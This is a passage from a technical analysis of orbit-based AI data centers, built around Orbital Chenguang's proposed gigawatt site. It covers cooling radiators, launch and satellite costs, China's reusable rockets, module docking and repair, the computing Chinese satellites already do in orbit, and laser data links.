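The radiators needed to cool a single satellite are a manageable size. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) calculates that a craft producing 175 to 275 kilowatts of heat, roughly the class of SpaceX's AI1, needs 225 to 350 square meters of radiating surface at 350 K. Absorbed heat increases that area by 25% to 67%, so the largest craft could need nearly 600 square meters.

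### From the chip to the panel

Chips limit how hot the radiator can be, because heat flows only from warmer to cooler things and the temperature drops at each step. Heat passes from the chip through its package into a cold plate, a metal plate usually with coolant running through it. The coolant carries the heat to pipes in the radiator, which spread it across the panel. If a chip had to stay below 85°C and the temperature dropped 30 degrees along the whole path, the panel would have to stay below 55°C, close to the middle column of the table.

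*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) does not account for this problem. It uses Elon Musk's claim that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 K (97°C) and assumes that the radiator is just as hot. On that assumption, a 40-kilowatt satellite needs only 38 square meters of radiating surface. At 330 K and an emissivity of 0.9, it would need 66 square meters, not counting the extra area needed to shed absorbed heat.

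Using a heat pump to make the radiator hotter than the chips would save less than 0.3 square kilometers of radiator but require at least one more square kilometer of solar panels. These figures assume a pump half as efficient as the theoretical best, which would use about 0.42 gigawatts to lift a gigawatt of heat from 330 to 400 K.

The space station uses a pumped cooling system. According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), water collects heat inside the cabins and passes it to ammonia outside, because ammonia is too toxic to have near the crew. Pumps push the ammonia through radiators that turn to stay in good positions for shedding heat, and heaters keep it from freezing when there is little heat to carry. Each of the two main loops can remove 35 kilowatts and moves about a kilogram of ammonia a second. At the same ratio, a gigawatt site would have to pump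 nearly 30 tonnes of ammonia a second, spread over many loops.

Heat pipes would remove the need for pumps. Liquid boils at the hot end of a sealed tube, the vapor condenses at the cold end and gives up its heat, and a wick draws the liquid back. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* finds it plausible that satellites of up to 100 kilowatts could rely on passive cooling. Heat pipes work best over short distances, so they suit small satellites or chips spread over a wide area.

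The most radical approach combines power, computing and cooling in each panel. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* describes thousands of such panels, each one to four square meters, with chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator. The physics is encouraging, because a panel that absorbs 90% of the sunlight on one face and radiates from both at an emissivity of 0.9 settles at about 58°C if heat spreads evenly through it. That average is the same whether or not the energy passes through a chip first. The drawback is that the cables, chips and memory modules must also be spread across the array, so data would travel much farther than in a compact rack.

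AI chips make it harder to spread heat evenly because they concentrate it in small spots. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends that the software that assigns work account for which parts of a chip each task heats. Processors that compute inside their memory could also help, though using them would be a bigger change than putting today's servers in orbit. *Space-CIM* (2026), from Iowa State University, finds that these processors heat up more evenly than GPUs and do more operations per watt across a wide range of radiator sizes.

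Punctures are another problem. If one megawatt's worth of radiator suffered one puncture every ten years, a gigawatt's worth would suffer 100 a year. In an undivided loop, one hole could drain all the coolant, so engineers would have to divide the radiators into many sections with valves between them, which adds weight. NASA keeps the station's two main loops physically apart for the same reason.

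### The space station as a yardstick

The station offers some of the best evidence of how large arrays and radiators perform after years in orbit, though it is old and its designers weren't trying to save weight for a data center.

| Part of the station | Performance | The same technology at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original solar arrays | Up to 160 kW in sunlight from about 2,500 m² | 16 km² |
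| One newer roll-out array | More than 20 kW from 118 m² | Just under 6 km² |
| One radiator for the power system | Up to 14 kW from 42 m²; weighs 741 kg | 71,000 radiators covering 3 km² and weighing 53,000 tonnes |
| Main cooling system | 70 kW | 14,300 systems |

The figure for the original arrays' area comes from NASA. Guinness World Records' *Largest solar panel array in space* gives their area as about 3,000 square meters, perhaps because it includes gaps and frames. It also gives the size of the newer arrays, which produce more than twice as much power per square meter as the original ones and would need about the same area as Turyshev's design.

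Radiators need more improvement. The station's radiators weigh 17 kilograms per square meter of panel, or about nine if both faces count, while Turyshev's example assumes five kilograms per square meter of radiating surface. The station's radiators perform poorly partly because they run cold. Its main ammonia loops supply coolant at about 3°C, and a panel at 57°C radiates about twice as much heat as one at 3°C. Chips tolerate more heat than astronauts do, so a data center can run its radiators hotter and shed more heat from the same area.

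### What better panels and radiators would save

Chenguang-1 carries concentrating solar cells and a graphene radiator, both meant to save weight. Reports on the satellite give no watts per kilogram for either, but the range among existing hardware suggests how much those figures could affect the weight.

Turyshev estimates that complete solar arrays produce 30 to 165 watts per kilogram and uses 100 in the one-megawatt example. At 100 watts per kilogram, the arrays for a gigawatt site would weigh about 16,900 tonnes. They would weigh 10,300 tonnes at 165 watts per kilogram and 56,000 tonnes at 30.

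Focusing sunlight with mirrors reduces the area of cells needed but not the total area of the array. With mirrors that focused sunlight tenfold, the ideal site would need a quarter of a square kilometer of cells, but the mirrors would still have to cover 2.45 square kilometers. The array gets lighter only if the mirrors and the frames that hold them in shape weigh less than the cells they replace. Concentrators can also lose most of their power when they point a few degrees off, and their mirrors can get dirty. Around 2000, fogged reflectors on several of Boeing's 702 satellites cut the power from their solar panels and shortened their working lives.

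Graphene helps a radiator by conducting heat well sideways through a very thin sheet. It doesn't change the radiation law, and no surface can have an emissivity above 1. Zhang's figure for Chenguang-1 is 500 watts shed per square meter. At that rate, if the temperature of a sheet a tenth of a millimeter thick falls by 20 degrees between the coolant pipe and the edge, an aluminum sheet could extend only about four centimeters from the pipe, while a good graphene film could extend about 11 centimeters. The graphene radiator would need fewer than half as many pipes, and a small hole between the pipes would do almost no harm.

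At Turyshev's range of 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter, radiators would shed roughly 250 to 50 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 19 for the station's. A gigawatt site's radiators would weigh 5,000 to 25,000 tonnes. Graphene might bring the weight close to the lower figure, but pipes, valves and hinges would limit the saving. The graphene film also has to keep good contact with the pipes through years of heating and cooling, and its coating absorbs more sunlight as it ages. Engineers will have to monitor Chenguang-1 for several years to learn how fast that happens.

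### One large station or many satellites

NSDPI compares a single giant satellite with a constellation of smaller ones. On a giant satellite, data stays on one structure, so the network is simple and delays are short. But panels kilometers long bend and oscillate, which makes the satellite harder to steer away from debris, and one failed subsystem could disable billions of dollars of equipment. In a constellation, the operator can replace satellites one at a time, but they may have to fly only hundreds of meters apart to exchange data fast enough, and could hit each other.

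The size of each spacecraft doesn't affect the total area of panels and radiators, and it has little effect on the weight of everything else. Turyshev estimates that structure, steering, propulsion, packaging and other such parts weigh 7 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt on a one-megawatt spacecraft, and 7 to 40 on a 100-kilowatt one. A site made of either size would also need spares, and satellites to handle communications with the ground.

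A single station would have to move power and heat much farther than a 100-kilowatt satellite, in which heat travels a few tens of meters at most. At Chenguang-1's 270 volts, a gigawatt would require a current of 3.7 million amperes. The station's engineers would need to use far higher voltages or place the computers next to the panels that power them, which would make the station more like a constellation of joined satellites. On large structures, arrays and antennas also block the radiators' view of space.

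Many of the published designs fall in between. The single-panel concept uses 16-megawatt satellites, so about 62 would make a gigawatt. *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* cites an IEEE Spectrum estimate of about 4,300 satellites, or 233 kilowatts each. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* proposes mixing satellite sizes, with large craft in the dawn-dusk orbit and small ones flying near the satellites whose data they process. SpaceX relies on large numbers of satellites instead. Its application specifies 100 gigawatts of new AI computing a year, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

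Repair may be the best engineering argument for a large site. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that each megawatt needs about 400 maintenance operations a year, about 70 for failures or worn-out parts and the rest for planned upgrades. A gigawatt would need about 1,100 a day. Robots could do this work in 560 to 700 hours per megawatt each year, so a gigawatt would need 64 to 80 robots working around the clock. Turyshev thinks permanent staff in orbit could make sense between several hundred megawatts and a gigawatt.

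But satellites can be repaired without being joined into a single structure. Turyshev's reference design groups ten active satellites of 100 kilowatts and one spare around a shared service depot, and each satellite can power and cool itself if the depot fails. Providing for repairs raises the total mass to 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt. For power and cooling, this cluster looks safer than the docked modules the Astro-future Institute has described. The institute would need another reason to dock the modules, such as faster connections between chips.

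### The physical limit and the unbuilt part

Even with perfect technology, a gigawatt site would be very large. Solar cells with an unlimited number of layers could convert at most about 68% of unconcentrated sunlight, so the site would need at least 1.1 square kilometers of cells. A perfect radiator emitting from both sides at 330 K would cover 0.74 square kilometers. The physics of power and heat doesn't rule out building two square kilometers of panels, or the roughly seven that Turyshev's assumptions require.

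How much this exceeds existing engineering depends on the design. A 100-kilowatt satellite would have about half the space station's power, and SpaceX's AI1 would have slightly less than the station's full power. Someone could probably build either in the next few years, but making thousands would be harder. A single gigawatt structure would be thousands of times more powerful than anything that has flown. The European study ASCEND starts with 50-kilowatt demonstrators and projects reaching a gigawatt only around mid-century, about 15 years after Beijing's date.

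The next useful evidence would be a satellite of at least 100 kilowatts that runs its chips at full power for months, including an eclipse season. If AI1 flies in late 2027 and does this, it will remove most of the doubt about cooling satellites of that size. Orbital Chenguang would still have to show that it can join modules into a system hundreds or thousands of times more powerful and keep the coolant flowing after the first punctures.

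## Launch, assembly and the cost of a gigawatt

A short formula gives a rough price for a gigawatt of computing in orbit:

cost = kilograms per kilowatt × 1,000,000 kilowatts × (launch price + building price, per kilogram) + chips

If each kilowatt of computing needs 10 kilograms of satellite and launch costs $2,000 per kilogram, a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost $20 billion to launch. That is more than twice Orbital Chenguang's $8.4 billion credit, and it excludes the cost of the satellites and chips. The owner would have to pay most of these costs again whenever the satellites wear out.

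### Better numbers for the formula

SpaceX expects its satellites to supply 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, or one kilowatt for every 10 kilograms, according to Fierce Network's *Space data centers*. The figures in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* put SpaceX's first Starlink satellites at 30 kilograms per kilowatt of solar panel output and later models at 20. Their weight per kilowatt of computing would be higher, because some of that power would never reach a chip. Turyshev's designs weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, and Chenguang-1 weighs about 67.

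The launch price is even less certain. SpaceX lists Falcon 9 at about $3,360 per kilogram. The launch price could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher.

The assumed cost of building the satellites, $1,000 per kilogram, is optimistic. It is close to what outside analysts think SpaceX spends on Starlinks, which it makes by the thousand. The table uses Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware.

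| Kilograms per kilowatt | Launch price per kilogram | Launch | Satellites | Total with chips | Share that $8.4 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $38 billion | 22% |
| 10 | $2,000 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $56 billion | 15% |
| 10 | $3,360 | $34 billion | $10 billion | $69 billion | 12% |
| 40 | $200 | $8 billion | $40 billion | $74 billion | 11% |
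| 40 | $2,000 | $80 billion | $40 billion | $146 billion | 6% |
| 40 | $3,360 | $134 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion | 4% |

Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $37.6 billion over five years, including electricity. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates $35 to $60 billion to build one and about $0.9 billion a year to run it. So only the cheapest orbital case matches the cost on the ground, and that case leaves out spare satellites, ground stations and operating staff.

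Satellite weight affects the total cost most. In the most expensive case, halving the weight would save $87 billion, because a lighter satellite costs less both to launch and to build. Halving the launch price would save $67 billion, the building price $20 billion and the price of chips $13 billion. If launches fell to $200 per kilogram and satellites still weighed 40 kilograms per kilowatt, halving the launch price again would save only $4 billion, while halving the weight would save $24 billion. Orbital Chenguang would therefore still face high manufacturing costs even if launches became cheap.

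The company would probably use Chinese chips, which cost less per kilowatt but do less computing. ChinaTalk's estimate for a 400-megawatt site implies $10.5 billion of chips per gigawatt. At that price, the full credit would buy between 5% and 37% of an orbital gigawatt. By the same estimate, a gigawatt on the ground in China would cost about $16.5 billion for chips and construction, so $8.4 billion would build about half of one there.

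Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years, so a site of 40,000 tonnes would need 8,000 tonnes of new satellites a year to stay the same size. Over ten years, its owner would pay the $74 billion in the table twice, or $147 billion, even with launches at $200 per kilogram. The owner of a site on the ground would pay at most $75 billion, and probably less, because the second set of chips could go in the same building.

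Disposing of old satellites could also affect the atmosphere. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burn up each year, leaving aluminum oxide that changes temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. One heavy gigawatt site, replaced every five years, would come close to that annual tonnage by itself.

### Why published estimates disagree

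To arrive at Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues spread the cost of launching a satellite over its life and compare it with what an American data center pays for power. At that price, launching a Starlink-type satellite costs about $810 per kilowatt per year, and launching other existing types costs up to $7,500. American data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on power. The researchers say this is not a full economic analysis, so the threshold does not show that orbit would be as cheap as the ground overall.

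The launch cost of $810 per kilowatt per year implies a satellite weighing about 20 kilograms per kilowatt, with the cost spread over five years. If the satellite cost $1,000 per kilogram to build, that would add $4,000 per kilowatt per year, five times the launch cost. The total of about $4,800 is twice the $2,400 that Forethought's figures imply for a data center on the ground, excluding chips. So $200 per kilogram is better understood as the price at which launching stops being the main obstacle.

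Turyshev gives a condition for actually breaking even:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L and B are the launch and building prices per kilogram, and m is the number of kilograms per kilowatt. C_link is the cost of communicating with the ground, C_ops is the cost of operations, and C_ground is the cost of the same kilowatt on the ground, excluding chips. If C_ground is Forethought's $12,000 per kilowatt and communications and operations are free, an operator could spend up to $1,200 per kilogram on launch and building combined at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, $600 at 20, and $300 at 40. A satellite that costs $1,000 per kilogram to build would exceed the last two limits even if launch were free.

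Other estimates are lower because they omit some costs. *When to compute in space* (2025) estimates that orbital power would cost roughly $5,000 per kilowatt, about the same as on the ground, if launches cost $2,500 per kilogram. The estimate includes only the cost of launching the solar arrays, and assumes that they produce 500 kilowatts per tonne, three times as much as the best arrays in Turyshev's range.

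*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* uses Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and the launch price of $200 per kilogram to estimate that launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion. The paper calls this modest, and it would be, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the satellites themselves. At the weights the paper gives for recent Starlinks, the launch cost would double to $4 billion.

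Andrew McCalip, who heads research and development at the space manufacturer Varda, has modeled the cost of a gigawatt, excluding chips. Fierce Network reports that his model gives $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, a ratio of 3.2. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both sides cuts the ratio to 1.8. Two analysts who agree on every price could therefore publish very different ratios, depending on whether they include chips.

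The forecasts also make different assumptions about who owns the rocket. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launching on Starship could cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram or less if it reused each part ten times, and $15 if it reused them a hundred times. At the highest estimates of SpaceX's profit margin, a customer would pay just under $250 per kilogram for a launch that costs SpaceX $60. McCalip concludes that a company can't succeed if it has to "pay margin at every interface", so it must make its own rockets and satellites. SpaceX makes both, but Orbital Chenguang relied on other companies to build and launch Chenguang-1. It would need very good terms from such suppliers to compete.

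Google's date depends on SpaceX's prices continuing to fall by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubles. Going from roughly $1,500 per kilogram, around Falcon Heavy's original price, to $200 takes nine more doublings, or about 500 times the mass. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that SpaceX would need about 180 Starship launches a year to reach $200 by 2035. With 70% fewer launches, the price would be about $300.

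This helps explain why Forethought, SemiAnalysis and BCG disagree about when data centers in orbit will cost no more than those on the ground. They expect Starship launch costs to fall at different rates, and BCG also expects far more chips to need replacing. None of their forecasts applies directly to a company that has to use Chinese rockets.

### Chinese rockets in late 2026

China made 44 launches in the first half of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, and put 223 satellites into orbit, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026). By the end of September, it had made 70 launches. ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026) describes all 70 as commercial, but the number only makes sense as the national total.

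The pace has since increased. The state's Long March rockets made their 675th flight on November 5 and their 683rd on November 29, according to Global Times' *China launches four new satellites into space* (2026). That is eight more flights in 24 days, not counting private rockets. China will probably finish the year with about 100 launches. SpaceX launched 12 to 16 Falcon 9s a month in 2025, so the Falcon 9 alone flew more often than all of China's rockets combined.

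The gap in tonnage is wider. If the 223 satellites averaged a tonne each, which is probably an overestimate, China is launching about 450 tonnes a year. A Falcon 9 can carry at least 20 Starlinks of about 800 kilograms each, or at least 16 tonnes. At its 2025 launch rate, Falcon 9 would carry between 2,300 and 3,100 tonnes a year if every flight were full.

Few Chinese companies publish launch prices. Industry estimates for recent commercial launches are mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 yuan per kilogram ($7,300 to $14,600), two to four times Falcon 9's list price. LandSpace has talked about lowering the price of launching on its Zhuque-3 to about 20,000 yuan ($2,900) per kilogram.

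It hopes to do so mainly by reusing the first stage, the lower part of the rocket, which has most of the engines. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) puts the first stage at about 70% of a rocket's cost and the propellant at only 1% to 3% of a launch's cost. If a company flies each first stage ten times and repairs cost nothing, a launch costs 37% as much as before, with 30% going to the parts it throws away and 7% to its share of the first stage. That would cut a cost of 50,000 yuan per kilogram to 18,500, so LandSpace's goal is plausible.

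But even endless reuse of the first stage can't cut the cost below 30% of its original level, which is 15,000 yuan or about $2,200 per kilogram. Getting close to $200 would take a rocket that also brings back its upper stage, as SpaceX intends Starship to do.

China recovered two rocket first stages in the summer of 2026. On July 10, a net on a platform more than 300 kilometers from the launch site caught a Long March 10B first stage. Global Times' *China enters rocket recovery era* (2026) calls this the first recovery by net anywhere. The rocket's upper stage is expendable, as Williams (2026) notes in *China Successfully Tests Reusable Long March-10B*. On August 19, a Zhuque-3 first stage landed on its legs in Gansu province.

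The table covers the Chinese rockets closest to reuse, most of which appear in ChinaTechNews' *China recovered its first reusable rocket* (2026).

| Rocket | Maker | Flights | First-stage recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long March 10B | CASC | Reached orbit on its first flight, July 2026 | Succeeded on the first flight |
| Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | Reached orbit in December 2025 and August 2026 | Failed, then succeeded |
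| Long March 12A | CASC | Reached orbit in December 2025 | Failed |
| Long March 12B | China Commercial Rocket Co. | First flew in 2026 | None known |
| Tianlong-3 | Space Pioneer | First flight failed in 2026; no later success known | None known |
| Kinetica-2 (Lijian-2) | CAS Space | Second flight reached orbit in November 2026 | None known |
| Pallas-1 | Galactic Energy | First flew in 2026 | None known |
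| Hyperbola-3 | i-Space | Not yet flown | None |

Recovering a stage saves money only if the company can fly it again cheaply. LandSpace says it is now moving from testing Zhuque-3's recovery to testing its reuse, which means inspecting the engines, tanks and legs to see how much life they have left. It aims to fly the recovered stage again within six months, according to a report linked in *El Zhuque 3 se convierte en el primer cohete comercial chino* (Wicho, 2026). CASC planned to refly its Long March 10B stage by the end of 2026, according to *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026). Neither stage was known to have flown again by early December.

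New rockets also fail, as Tianlong-3 did and as Galactic Energy's Ceres-2 did on its first flight in 2026. Ceres-2 recovered quickly, putting four payloads into orbit on November 7, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Advances Orbital Intelligence with Dual Launches* (2026). Kinetica-2 had launched a group of internet satellites four days earlier, TMTPost reported. Ceres-2 is too small to matter much for a gigawatt site. Tianlong-3 matters more because Space Pioneer designed it to compete with Falcon 9.

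The companies are also learning to launch more often. CAS Space planned monthly flights of its small Lijian-1 for the second half of 2026 and has set up a moving production line for rockets in Guangzhou, Song reports. Deng (2026) reported in *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* that LandSpace launched two of its older Zhuque-2E rockets 29 days apart. The second carried the eight ADA Space satellites. ADA Space wants about 1,000 computing satellites operating before 2030, so it will compete with Orbital Chenguang for rockets.

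### How many flights between 2031 and 2035

The Beijing plan leaves five years, 2031 to 2035, to launch the large site. A rocket carries less to a dawn-dusk orbit at 750 kilometers than to the lower orbits that companies usually quote, because it must climb higher and gains no speed from the Earth's rotation. Ten tonnes per flight to that orbit is a reasonable guess for the new Chinese reusable rockets.

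| Tonnes per flight | Flights for 10,000 tonnes | Flights a year | Flights for 40,000 tonnes | Flights a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (new Chinese reusable rockets) | 1,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 800 |
| 16 (Falcon 9 with Starlinks, to a lower orbit) | 625 | 125 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 100 (rocket of Starship's size) | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |

Putting even the lightest version of the site in orbit with medium-sized rockets would take twice as many launches a year as China now makes in total. Other Chinese constellations already need about 500 launches a year. Medium-sized rockets seem unable to launch the 40,000-tonne version by 2035.

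SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 stage in December 2015, reflew one 15 months later and took until 2025 to reach about 165 launches a year. If Chinese companies progress at the same pace after their landings in 2026, they will reach that rate in about 2036. They may go faster, since they are copying a method that works and several are trying at once, but each also has to build its own factories and launch pads.

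A much larger rocket would need fewer flights. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* estimates that the current Starship could lift 10,000 tonnes in about 50 flights, or 200 tonnes per flight. SpaceX has usually quoted about 100 tonnes for this version, so 100 flights is a safer estimate. China's Long March 9 is planned to be about the same size. If it first flies in 2033, at the late end of expectations, it would have to make about 33 flights a year from the start to launch the lightest site on time. No rocket that big has flown nearly that often in its first three years.

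The plan's date depends on a satellite industry that can build satellites at about 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a giant Chinese rocket that works soon after its first flight. Orbital Chenguang controls neither, so a delay of five years or more seems likely even if the company gets the money.

### Joining the modules

Zhang Shancong wants the site to grow by docking modules, so robots would have to attach each new module after launch. China has a good record at this on a small scale. Its cargo ships dock automatically with the Tiangong space station, and its engineers assembled the station's three main modules in 2021 and 2022. The lightest gigawatt site would weigh about 140 times as much as Tiangong, which weighs about 70 tonnes.

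If each 10-tonne load were one module, the lighter site would need a docking every 44 hours for five years, and a 40,000-tonne site would need one every 11 hours. Even if 99% of dockings succeeded, the lighter site would have about ten failures. A module that hits the structure too hard can break panels or coolant pipes and scatter debris.

To dock, a new module has to match the site's orbit, find the site's port with cameras and lasers, approach at a few centimeters a second and latch on. Robots then connect the data links, and power cables if the modules share electricity. Coolant lines are the hardest to join, because the couplings must not leak. Designers could avoid them by giving each module its own radiator, but the modules would then need enough room that their panels don't shade one another.

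The site would also get harder to approach as it grew. Exhaust from a visiting craft's thrusters can make large, thin panels swing. Each new module moves the site's center of mass and changes how it bends, so its steering software needs new settings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the need for assembly as one reason Google chose groups of small satellites instead. Those satellites don't have to dock, but they have to fly only 100 to 200 meters apart, which makes them difficult to steer.

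Orbital Chenguang could do the same, and a group of free-flying satellites could start earning money after the first few launches. A docked site could also start small, but one bad docking could then endanger every part already in orbit.

### Repairing or replacing

Turyshev's cost model assumes that nobody visits the satellites. The operator monitors them remotely, updates their software, keeps some in reserve and launches new ones as old ones fail. Starlink works this way, and for satellites of about 100 kilowatts it is probably cheaper than servicing visits.

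Sending a robot to replace a failed server is worthwhile only if delivering and fitting the new one costs less than the working equipment left unused by the failure. As a rough example, suppose a server with eight chips, using 15 kilowatts, fails early in the satellite's life. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 600 kilograms of working panels, radiators and structure are left unused. That equipment cost $720,000 if launch costs $200 per kilogram and building costs $1,000 per kilogram, or $2.6 million at Falcon 9's launch price. The repair has to cost even less if the satellite is already halfway through its life. Cheaper launches reduce both the cost of the repair and the value of the equipment it saves.

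Robots have worked on satellites before, though slowly. In 2020 an American craft docked with an aging communications satellite and took over its steering, and in 2022 China's Shijian-21 towed a dead satellite out of the way. Each job took months of preparation and involved no work inside the satellite. A repair robot for a data center would have to open a panel, disconnect power and cooling, pull out a server untouched for years and fit another. Designers can make this easier with standard trays and connectors, though these add some weight.

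Repair is more valuable at a docked site, because the owner can't let a failed module burn up while its neighbors keep working. Docking also makes disposal expensive. NASA agreed in 2024 to pay SpaceX up to $843 million for a craft to bring down the International Space Station, which weighs about 420 tonnes. At the same price per tonne, removing the lightest gigawatt site would cost about $20 billion, as much as launching it in the opening example. The owner could save much of that by designing modules that undock and steer themselves down, but each would then need its own engine and fuel, which would add weight.

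## Chips, data links and the work satellites already do

To earn back its launch costs, Orbital Chenguang would need chips that survive in orbit, data links fast enough to make them work as one computer, and paying customers. Chinese satellites have already done a good deal of computing in space, nearly all of it on data that satellites collected.

### What the satellites have done

The Three-Body constellation has the longest list of results. 反熵 reports that its first 12 satellites can each perform up to 744 TOPS (trillion operations a second) and 5,000 TOPS together. Twelve satellites at 744 TOPS would total almost 9,000, so some must have much weaker computers than the best one. Chenguang-1 alone is rated at five times the combined total of all 12, but its rating is for 4-bit arithmetic, and 反熵 doesn't give the precision for the Three-Body figures.

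By February 2026 engineers had linked six of the 12 satellites in orbit, using one operating system to share computing, storage and network capacity among them. The satellites were also running ten AI models, including two with 8 billion parameters that were the largest in orbit, according to Jiang Yun's (江耘) *三体计算星座实现星间组网突破* (2026) in the Science and Technology Daily. Engineers had uploaded six of the ten from the ground, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen language model with 600 million parameters. Each 8-billion-parameter model would fit on a single high-end gaming card, and the largest models on the ground are more than a hundred times bigger.

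Detecting gamma-ray bursts is the clearest success. The model processes data from X-ray detectors on two of the satellites and cuts the daily download by a factor of about 10,000. Dai Kailin's (戴凯霖) *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026), a report for Zhejiang Online, gives the model's accuracy as 99%. Dai doesn't say how many bursts that covers or how many the model missed. Bursts are rare, so a model could score 99% by correctly rejecting background noise and still miss some of them.

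Other tests used pictures of the Earth. On November 12, 2025, during routine photography, a model detected a fire in northwestern China and classified it as probably burning straw. On February 6, 2026, three satellites jointly mapped ice-covered water, according to the China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座* (2026). They took the pictures, processed them, passed data to each other, ran the model and sent the result to Earth. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese satellites can work together, though a gigawatt site would have to coordinate thousands of computers.

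ADA Space, which built the 12 satellites, used them in November 2025 to run Qwen3, a general-purpose language model. Answering a question took less than two minutes from start to finish, according to Xinhua's *From ground to orbit* (2026). A chatbot on the ground usually starts answering within a second or two, so this was a demonstration rather than a service. The company has also used a model in orbit to control a robot on the ground, and that system passed 19 technical tests by CAICT in April 2026.

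ADA Space has more ambitious plans for the eight satellites it launched on October 14. Deng reports that they are meant to train AI models in orbit, exchange data by laser and test a liquid cooling system of about 10 kilowatts with large folding radiators. The company had announced no results by early December. Its full plan calls for 2,400 satellites to run models and 400 to train them, with a total training capacity on the order of a million PFLOPS. Each training satellite would need about 2,500 PFLOPS, more than 3,000 times the rating of the best one launched in 2025.

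The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has concentrated on software. Its cloud, which runs on 16 satellites and seven ground stations, lets a user submit a job, follow its progress and collect the result without an engineer handling each step. The university has also tested ways to replace programs and update models on a satellite after launch. A gigawatt site would need the same tools. 反熵 considers them as important as computing speed, because without them every satellite needs its own custom software and costs rise with each launch.

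More than 100 users had tried the service by the end of August, but they had made only hundreds of computing requests in total, according to Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). The service's coverage was just over 10%, so most users presumably had to wait for a satellite.

### Why this work pays

Satellites have so little time to download data that an onboard computer that discards useless data makes the rest of the satellite more valuable. For example, Li Chao (李超) of Zhejiang Lab told Dai that a satellite used to have to send a picture to the ground before anyone knew whether clouds had spoiled it. Now a model can check at once, stop the job and schedule another attempt.

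Speed can matter even more than saved bandwidth. S·AIDC-1, a satellite with a camera and an AI computer that flew in September 2026, is supposed to cut the wait between picture and answer from hours to minutes, according to Yicai Global's *China's CAS Space Sends AI Computing Power Satellite Into Space* (2026). A fire alert, for example, contains little more than a place, a time and an estimated area, so it can travel over almost any radio link.

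Some proposed uses are less convincing. A weather satellite that joined the Three-Body constellation in July carries AI forecasting models, and one of its engineers said it could in theory send down a new forecast on every pass over China. But AI weather models normally start from a description of the whole atmosphere, which forecasting centers assemble from many satellites, balloons and ground stations. A forecast based mainly on one satellite's observations will probably be worse. Wang Yuchen's (汪雨晨) *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (2026), another Zhejiang Online report, doesn't compare the two kinds of forecast.

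### Sending data by laser

Better links to the ground would reduce the shortage. In January 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Aerospace Information Research Institute used new software to raise the speed of the laser link on its satellite AIRSAT-02 from 60 to 120 gigabits a second, without changing the hardware. The longest continuous transmission lasted 108 seconds and carried 12.656 terabits, or about 1.6 terabytes.

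At that speed, a satellite with 80 minutes of contact a day could send down 72 terabytes, nearly three-quarters of the 0.1 petabytes that a remote-sensing satellite can generate. This would require clear skies at every station, because clouds block the beam. Air turbulence also bends and blurs it. An operator could build spare stations in several dry places, which would cost much less than a gigawatt of computers in orbit. Fast links would weaken the case for processing everything on board, though urgent alerts would still benefit from onboard processing.

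Lasers between satellites avoid clouds and turbulence, but their beams spread as they travel, so distance limits how fast they can send data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 kilometers, so a receiving telescope of the same size collects less than two millionths of a watt. Halving the distance quadruples the received power, which allows a higher data rate. Google therefore wants satellites a few hundred meters apart, where they could use the same high-speed equipment as data centers on the ground and send data on many colors of light at once.

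| Link | Speed in one direction |
|---|---|
| Lasers sold for use between satellites | 1 to 100 gigabits a second |
| AIRSAT-02 to the ground, 2026 | 120 gigabits a second |
| NASA's TBIRD satellite to the ground, 2023 | 200 gigabits a second |
| Laser Starcom's two test satellites | 400 gigabits a second |
| Google's laboratory test over a short distance | 800 gigabits a second |
| Google's target for one link between neighboring satellites | about 10,000 gigabits a second |
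| All links from one server rack to the rest of a large ground cluster | 57,600 gigabits a second |

The last figure comes from *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, who assumes 72 links of 100 gigabytes a second for each rack. Together, those links would be 480 times as fast as the AIRSAT-02 link. A gigawatt cluster would have about 8,000 such racks.

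### Answering questions and training models

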